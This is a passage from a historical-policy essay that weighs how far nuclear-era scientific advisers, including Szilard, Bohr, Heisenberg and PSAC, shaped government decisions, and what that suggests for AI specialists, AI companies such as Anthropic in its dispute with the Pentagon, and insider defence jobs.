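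| Panel against a demonstration, 1945 | After the committee's first recommendation | Yes, Stimson | No | Assumption of use | Officials rejected the idea before the panel reported |
| Panel on telling the Soviets, 1945 | Yes | Yes | The committee's and Stimson's did | Bush and Conant's earlier advice | The committee had chosen secrecy on May 31 |
| Stimson on Kyoto, 1945 | Yes | Yes | The target list changed | None strong | Hiroshima had no such defender |
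| Lawrence and Alvarez for the Super, 1949 | Yes | Truman only indirectly | McMahon repeated their argument | Soviet atomic test | The same idea got little support before that test |
| Fermi and Rabi's pledge, 1949 | Yes | Perhaps on paper | No | No change to explain | Bush's similar plan failed in 1952 |
| PSAC on a test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Eisenhower's policy did | Public protest | No moratorium while Strauss controlled the advice |
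| Fallout campaign, 1963 treaty | Yes | Yes | Khrushchev's did | Cuban missile crisis | He refused a similar treaty in 1959 |
| Critics of missile defence, 1969–72 | Yes | Through Congress | Nixon turned to bargaining | Cost, Vietnam, local protest | Johnson heard the same case and deployed |
| Sakharov on missile cuts, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Already moving | Yakovlev's memo | None close |
| JASON on the test ban, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Grew firmer | Talks already under way | None close |

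Nearly all of this advice arrived in time and reached someone with power, so the first two checks barely separate the cases. The British report does best on the other three. Stimson's defence of Kyoto also does well, but he had authority over the Army that no scientist had.

Much the same advice on the Super, the test ban treaty and missile defence had failed a few years earlier. The advice was therefore not enough on its own, but it may still have been necessary.

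Fermi and Rabi's pledge raises a different problem, because the historian has to imagine that Truman considered it. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, advises changing as little of the past as possible. If leaders missed an option because information accidentally failed to reach them, the historian needs only a small change to imagine them considering it. If they ignored it because they thought its drawbacks were too great, the historian must change their beliefs as well.

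Bundy's case for a missed chance is therefore strongest if poor staff work kept the pledge from Truman. Bush's failure in 1952 suggests that Truman's advisers would have rejected it anyway, which would leave the case at its weakest. Fearon cites Bundy's *Danger and Survival* as a careful historical treatment of such arguments.

### Where the checks break down

The definition of influence gives an odd result when a decision has several sufficient causes. If either of two warnings would have been enough, as with the mayor's two engineers, neither adviser made a difference alone. The historian should then treat the two warnings as one cause.

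Levy points out that knowing something was sufficient for an outcome doesn't tell us what would have happened without it. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, conclude that claims about necessary conditions are among the most useful for testing explanations of single cases. Asking whether Roosevelt could have approved the bomb project in 1941 without the British report is more informative than asking whether the report was enough to persuade him.

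Rival explanations can also work together. In 2019 Collier added a note to his article to correct the impression that one explanation must exclude the other. The Soviet test in 1949 frightened officials, and Lawrence campaigned to persuade them how to respond, so historians don't have to choose between the two as the cause of the decision.

An adviser can matter even if he changes only the timing of a decision. Many accounts of the Vietnam War blame American escalation partly on a 1965 attack on the base at Pleiku, but Bundy, then in the White House, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Advisers may be just as replaceable. If another would soon have said the same thing, the first affected only the timing, and his importance depends on what happened in the meantime. A few months' delay therefore mattered far less for the hydrogen bomb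 in 1949 than it would have for the atomic bomb in 1941.

Claims about delay are also more reliable when they cover a short period, because every further step adds uncertainty. If each of five steps is 80 per cent likely to follow from the one before, the whole chain is only 33 per cent likely. York's dates for a delayed Soviet superbomb are therefore much less secure than the claim that the General Advisory Committee held up Truman's decision.

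An adviser may prevent harm without leaving any evidence. An official who drops a reckless idea after a conversation has no reason to write a memo about it. The historian Niall Ferguson would limit counterfactuals to options that people at the time considered and wrote down, but Levy objects that people do not record everything and that some records disappear. Ferguson's rule would exclude many of the cases in which an adviser helped most, but without it anyone could claim to have stopped a disaster that nobody else remembers.

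Asking what traces the danger itself should have left gives a partial answer. Collier teaches process tracing with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog's silence is a clue because the dog would have barked at a stranger. Similarly, a missing document is evidence only if the event would normally have produced one.

### The German uranium project

The best-known claim that insiders prevented a nuclear weapon is about Germany. The German army put a group of scientists to work on uranium in September 1939. The physicist Werner Heisenberg was their intellectual leader, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was one of his closest collaborators. The group never built a bomb or a working reactor. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back.

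Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* brought the idea of conscious sabotage to a larger audience. Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, complains that the play left many people believing it. Heisenberg had only hinted that the Germans may have built no bomb because they did not really want one.

The most revealing evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Mark Walker describes how their explanations changed after they heard about Hiroshima on August 6.

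The German scientists interned at Farm Hall did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg thought the story came from "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it". The nine o'clock news convinced them, and they discussed whether they could have built a bomb themselves. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker said they had been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war.

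The scientists then asked whether they had wanted a bomb. Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed "because all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said at once that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, told a colleague that it was "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say so, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Mark Walker calls this stage the construction of a legend.

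The recordings are better evidence than a memoir because the scientists apparently did not know about the microphones. In them, the moral explanation appears only after the news of Hiroshima, and two colleagues reject it. But the recordings do not show that Weizsäcker was lying about his own motives.

The recordings are also evidence of what Heisenberg knew, since he could only have withheld a workable design if he understood how a bomb worked. On August 6 he doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, and Hahn reminded him that he had once said a bomb would need very little. A week later Heisenberg presented a better calculation, but it was still inaccurate, which weakens any argument from Hahn's reminder that he had known all along. Mark Walker attributes much of the confusion to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been completely outdone.

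Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, think the German scientists' ignorance was real. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. The scientists had no equivalent of the memorandum in which Frisch and Peierls explained to the British how a bomb could work, so German officials had no basis for committing large resources.

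An army report of February 1942 described plutonium as a promising explosive in its introduction and conclusion. According to Popp and colleagues, its technical chapters, based on 140 secret reports, show that nobody had followed up the idea. The whole project cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

The historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker thinks the state did not make the industrial effort a bomb required, but that the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject the second claim, pointing out that the project did no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235, which was central to the British report, and that its members had time to publish on other subjects. But they may overstate the scientists' ignorance. Wellerstein notes that in 1942 army scientists estimated that a bomb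 would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which is essentially correct.

The timing of events weakens the claim of restraint on the first two checks. In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, the army received orders to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. It then decided to give up the uranium project. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced that a bomb was hopeless only in June 1942, so whatever the scientists told him then cannot explain the army's earlier decision.

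Even if the scientists persuaded Speer, that would not show they were holding back. Popp and colleagues think Heisenberg was entirely correct that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war. An honest physicist who wanted Hitler to win would have said the same thing as a reluctant one, so the ratio, as used in the worked example, is close to one.

Better evidence of restraint comes from how two of the physicists handled cyclotrons, the machines that could then make small samples of plutonium for study. Germany had captured one in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. Heisenberg blocked plans to move the Copenhagen machine to Germany, with help from Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the Foreign Office. Wolfgang Gentner, who helped the French finish the Paris machine, kept members of the uranium project from using it. These actions slowed any work on plutonium.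 But Heisenberg and Gentner may also have been protecting foreign colleagues and their laboratories, which they could have done whatever they thought about a bomb.

Max von Laue, a physicist at Farm Hall who had not worked on uranium, told his son that Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb because no physicist could have obtained the resources and because basically none of them wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. If the lack of resources was enough by itself to prevent a bomb, the physicists' reluctance made no difference to the outcome, even if it was real.

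The claim is harder to dismiss for 1940. Popp and colleagues estimate that a determined programme begun by the middle of that year would have had a very small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs in time. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in a few days without an official request, and nobody in Germany did the same. The reason may have been caution about helping a brutal government or a lack of interest, and Popp and colleagues write that "We will never know."

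The German failure also somewhat supports the view that the British report mattered, because a country with able physicists but no such report never began a bomb programme. But other differences could also explain this. Germany was poorer, and an atomic bomb seemed unnecessary after its quick victory over France in 1940.

### Biases in the record

Many of the documents historians rely on for these checks come from people with an interest in the answer. The most important example is Stimson's 1947 article in *Harper's*, which quoted the Scientific Panel's rejection of a demonstration. A reader would naturally conclude that the panel's advice had helped settle the matter, although the Interim Committee had already recommended the bombing.

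Stimson left his hope of restraining Stalin out of his account, so readers at the time could not weigh that hope as a rival cause, as the fourth check requires. Conant, who urged Stimson to write the account, had sat on the Interim Committee, so one of the advisers whose influence historians want to measure helped shape the first full account of the decision.

The transcripts of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing distort the record in a different way, because the hearing gave people a motive to exaggerate his influence. It also encouraged the two-camp story that Galison and Bernstein reject. Oppenheimer's accusers blamed him for slowing the hydrogen bomb, so they had reason to portray him as powerful. His defenders had to show how much he had done for the country's weapons. Historians who quote Whitman's praise of Oppenheimer's work with the military as a measure of his influence should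 take that setting into account.

Scientists writing memoirs have reason to claim credit for treaties and to play down their part in weapons that later became unpopular. Officials, in contrast, may understate the scientists' influence. Levy cites evidence that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. An official looking back may sincerely believe he would have made the same choice without advice, so advice that changed his decision can seem only to have confirmed it. Diaries and letters written before the outcome avoid this error, although their writers may still have been thinking of posterity.

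Historians also have biases. Wellerstein told Thomas that historians of science have "a disciplinary bias towards making scientists the center of our stories". A researcher who begins with Oppenheimer's papers will find many letters in which he gives advice, but less evidence of what the recipients did with it. Starting with the president's papers makes advisers seem less influential, because an idea may have passed through several offices and lost its author's name before it reached him.

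Wellerstein also thinks diplomatic historians tend to assume that someone either knew a thing or did not, when understanding is often partial and confused. This complicates the third check, because if an official half understood a proposal before the meeting and understood it better afterwards, the papers may not record any change of mind. He also finds that historians have repeatedly cited many pioneering works of the 1980s and 1990s without checking them against the original documents. Several books that repeat a claim about an adviser's influence may therefore all depend on one person's reading of a single document.

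## What the nuclear record can and cannot tell people working on AI

Writers on AI also tend to rely on a few histories of the bomb. Ord and Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, both draw heavily on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Tallarita finds that the physicists' reasons for continuing their work closely resemble those AI developers give today, and he concludes that someone is extremely likely to build a superintelligent AI if it is possible. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have "considerable influence and agency". Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that Einstein's letter prompted the project, a claim Wellerstein doubts.

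*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about treaties, inspection agencies or safety rules. Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare, but Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply concepts and warnings about policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, some researchers have revived the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

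This defence works less well for questions about influence, because using the history to predict whether an adviser will persuade a government requires the two situations to be alike in the ways that matter. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also warn that nuclear history is a sample of one. The twelve pieces of advice compared in the previous section are not independent cases, because most involved the same government, the same rivalry with Moscow and often the same physicists.

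### Must scientists hold power themselves?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (2021), a case study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, makes the boldest claim about influence, that to influence decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco's *Linkpost*, 2022). In their view, prestige, expertise, good arguments and access are not enough. They describe how Szilard, Bohr and others failed to change how the government ran the Manhattan Project, whether it bombed Japan and what it did about the Soviet Union.

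Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) makes a similar case by comparing Szilard with Bush. Szilard arrived in Berlin in 1920 without credentials and won over its leading physicists with his ideas. He expected Washington to work the same way. But when a British scientist urged Conant to speed up work on fission, Conant cut him short because he had gone outside official channels. When Lawrence also complained about the pace, Bush told him he could raise it within the official research committee or act on his own as an outsider.

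Bush had gone outside those channels himself. In 1940 he gathered support in the military, Congress and the White House for a new research organisation that would report directly to the president, and Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who called this "an end run, a grab". He succeeded because he understood Washington and had colleagues ready to staff the organisation. He also asked for less than Szilard did, since he generally left policy on using the weapons to generals and politicians.

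When Bush pressed for a policy, he had little more success than Szilard. He sat on Roosevelt's top policy group for the bomb, but Roosevelt overruled him on the partnership with Britain, and Truman did not take his advice to tell the Soviets about the bomb. Burja and Lerangis could answer that Bush was still just an adviser. But if only the president counts as the decision-maker, their claim is nearly true by definition and of little use to anyone choosing a career.

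Some scientists without such posts also affected decisions. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant held no office in the American government, yet their work and lobbying helped the United States build the bomb sooner. The young scientists who lobbied against the May-Johnson bill in 1945 had no official position either. These cases show that studying only Szilard's and Bohr's defeats makes outsiders look weaker than they were, though the cases do not refute the claim that outsiders are unreliable.

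Langosco accepts a weaker version of the claim, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work in. He is sympathetic to the stronger version but not fully convinced. He infers that worried researchers in the leading AI laboratories will not be enough if other people make the crucial decisions, such as what to publish and whether to use a hundred times more computing power on a larger version of a model that seems safe.

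Ramiro, a commenter on Langosco's post, doubted that Szilard and Bohr had failed through naivety. He thought they had attempted something very hard, and that officials regarded them as experts on building the bomb, not on using it. He contrasted their efforts with the Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering, and suggested that the biologists' conclusions had been closer to governments' interests. Langosco agreed and quoted a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which found that better policymaking would probably not have brought about international control in 1945 or 1946.

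Ramiro's explanation fits the nuclear cases better than either version of the claim. It also limits how far Langosco's advice applies, because understanding Washington better would not have given Roosevelt a reason to want what Bohr wanted. Understanding an institution may be most useful for learning early that it will not agree.

### Ord's lessons

Ord is more optimistic about what individuals can do. He thinks several people may have changed the date of a working bomb by a year or more, or changed how governments used it. But he admits that his list is subjective and favours people whose actions were easy to observe. The list includes Bohr for devising a promising way to avoid a cold war, although no government adopted his plan.

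Some of Ord's best examples of influence are from before the government took over the research. After the discovery of fission, Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite inaccurately, and came to depend on a vulnerable supply of heavy water instead. Ord thinks they probably had to do this because Fermi did not publish. But he notes that Soviet scientists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice, so publishing Fermi's measurements might have made no difference.

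In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium, and asked whether to keep it secret. Szilard asked him to delay publication, and Turner did. Ord thinks the paper would have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs, but he also says the Germans understood plutonium's potential by July 1940. The delay is more likely to have mattered in the Soviet Union, which learned of the plutonium route to a bomb from spies in 1943.

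Ord bases his most direct lesson for AI on those spies. Key ideas from the American and British programmes reached the Soviets roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. Some people have proposed building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it reaches human-level general intelligence. Ord objects that rivals would be too close behind to leave time for this, so safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful. He concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and he is guessing that others could do it again. Still, his argument is easier to defend than most lessons about influence because it does not depend on what any official would have done without advice.

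In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group, and Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss it or suggest ideas. Ord also calls this a large mistake and thinks the government should have commissioned written advice that it had no obligation to follow. Commissioning advice does not guarantee restraint, since the Scientific Panel endorsed the bombing when asked for advice in 1945. But advice in 1942 or 1943 would have reached officials before they had spent years assuming they would use the bomb.

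The scientists had more control over the technical question of whether an atomic explosion could destroy the world. In 1942 Teller noticed that the heat might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, and further calculations convinced the physicists, including Teller, that this could not happen. Secrecy prevented any outside review. Ord is uneasy about relying on such calculations, because the Los Alamos scientists later predicted five megatons for the 1954 Bravo test and got fifteen. They had assumed that a form of lithium would stay inert, but it added to the explosion.

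Officials could not check the physics, so the scientists' judgement effectively decided whether the test was safe to hold. The work of people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities is closer to this than to the petitions of 1945. An AI evaluator may have similar authority over a technical finding, but none over what a government does with a system once it passes.

### Who controls the technology

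The US government has encouraged comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The historian Adam Tooze objects in Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026) that AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he suspects that people choose such analogies because they are comforting, since the nuclear arms race is a story in which governments managed the danger.

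Private ownership matters a great deal for influence, because it gives the heads of AI companies a power that no physicist had in 1945. Gibbons compares them with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. A company head can similarly decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through what others did with it.

| | Manhattan Project scientist, 1945 | Head of an AI company, 2026 | AI specialist in a defence ministry |
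|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | The government | The company | Often an outside supplier |
| Can this person withhold it? | No | Yes, at some risk | Rarely |
| Who decides on military use? | Officials | Officials, within any terms the company can enforce | Officials, perhaps including the specialist's superiors |
| Can this person object in public? | Not about secret work | Usually | Not about secret work |

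Two decisions in 2026 illustrate the difference. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model because of its hacking ability. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and withheld their methods from the public.

The closest nuclear precedent for these decisions is the period from 1939 to 1940, when physicists still controlled their own results. Szilard persuaded Fermi and Turner to keep quiet, but not Joliot-Curie, whose papers made the chain reaction public. AI companies have the same difficulty. Because the two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, neither could have kept the subject secret alone. A company can delay the spread of a result by withholding it, but the length of the delay depends on its rivals.

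A company that warns the government about a danger has little say over how officials use the information. They may use it to repair vulnerable systems, but also for espionage.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A Palladium article considers whether Szilard would have kept control of nuclear technology if he had run his own Manhattan Project, or "simply lost a bigger fight". A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives a partial answer for AI. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

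In March 2026, after months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and President Donald Trump imposed a government-wide ban. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

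The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider.

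Anthropic could refuse to supply its product on the Pentagon's terms, a power the Chicago scientists lacked. It could also go to court, where it won part of its case. But the company says the supply-risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned the appeals court that the ruling would expose other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. As in Oppenheimer's case, officials used security powers against someone who had disagreed with them, and others may be more cautious as a result.

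It is harder to tell whether the refusal restrained the military. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. If a rival provides an equally good model without the two limits, Anthropic's refusal will have changed who supplies the military but not what the military does. If the replacement is worse or takes longer to install, the refusal will at least have delayed some uses. The rulings cannot settle this because they deal with what the government may do to a company.

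### The case for taking an insider job

An AI specialist who wants to limit the military's use of the technology could instead join a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. The best nuclear argument for this is PSAC's work on the test ban. Eisenhower paused testing after PSAC's members gained access to him, which suggests that the choice of experts who advise a president can matter, although public protest was also growing.

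PSAC's members could also answer a technical objection that officials could not assess on their own. An AI specialist might do the same by showing that a targeting system fails too often for soldiers to rely on it. This argument appeals to something officers already want, as did Stimson's warning that bombing Kyoto could turn the Japanese against the United States. But concerns about reliability can also count against restraint. The appeals court worried about a model that stopped working because of its safety limits.

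Inside experience can also be useful later. Garwin and Bethe were experienced government advisers when they published their case against missile defence, so senators had reason to take them seriously. Someone who never joins also leaves the post to others, who may care less about restraint.

Nuclear weapons may have made officials unusually dependent on experts, though. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on a book about Cold War scientists, relays Commander Michael Axel's argument that policymakers felt pressure to rely on experts' forecasts because nuclear weapons were so rarely used. Officials who use AI every day can form their own opinions of it, so they may need specialists less for ordinary decisions, but they would still need forecasts about rare or unprecedented failures.

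### The case against

The main objection is that officials usually hire specialists to make a weapon work, as they did with the physicists on the Target Committee. An AI specialist who improves a targeting system will certainly contribute to its use but may not be able to limit it.

A specialist's influence depends more on the job than on the institution. Someone who writes the requirements for a system, or who must approve it before use, has some control over a decision. Someone who builds one component may have no more say than a young physicist at Los Alamos had. Bush's example suggests asking, before accepting a job, which decisions it covers and who can overrule the person who holds it.

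Even someone in a senior post can arrive too late to influence a decision. The Chicago scientists wrote their report after officials had settled on the kind of target. In an AI programme, officials may make the comparable choices when they draft a contract or decide how much human approval a system will require. Someone who arrives just before deployment would have to persuade them to reverse a choice, which is usually harder than influencing one they haven't made yet.

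A specialist also has to compare herself with the person who would otherwise get the job. If that person would give the same warnings, her presence changes little, however good her advice. Nuclear history is little help in making this comparison. Another physicist could have calculated the height at which the Hiroshima bomb should explode, but nobody knows whether another secretary of war would have spared Kyoto. Restraint may be rarer than technical skill in a weapons office, which would make a cautious specialist harder to replace. But such offices may also avoid hiring people who are openly cautious.

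Finally, a scientist may lend her reputation to a decision that officials have already made. Stimson later used the Scientific Panel's advice to defend the bombing, and an AI safety researcher's approval could similarly reassure legislators.

Even a small loss of outside opposition can cancel what an insider gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency is deciding whether a person must approve every strike an AI system proposes. With an ordinary specialist in the post, there is a 40 per cent chance that the agency requires approval. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that legislators later impose the rule. The total chance of getting the rule is:

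0.40 + (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.52

A well-known safety researcher takes the job instead and raises the agency's figure to 45 per cent. But if the agency decides against the rule, her presence reassures legislators, and the chance that they step in falls to 10 per cent. The total is now:

0.45 + (0.55 × 0.10) = 0.505

She has moved the agency in the direction she wanted but made the rule slightly less likely overall. If her presence had reduced the legislators' figure only to 15 per cent, the total would have risen to about 53 per cent, and joining would have helped. Nobody can know such figures in advance, so the example shows only that she should count her effect on critics outside the agency as well as on colleagues inside it.

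People also change their minds once they are inside, as Bethe and Oppenheimer did over the hydrogen bomb, though this doesn't always mean they have given in. *Strange Stability* raises the possibility that experts' arguments about AI are also contests for money and influence. A specialist who joins an agency could write down beforehand which uses she would refuse to support and what she expects the agency to do without her. The note would help her tell later whether the agency's position or her own had changed.
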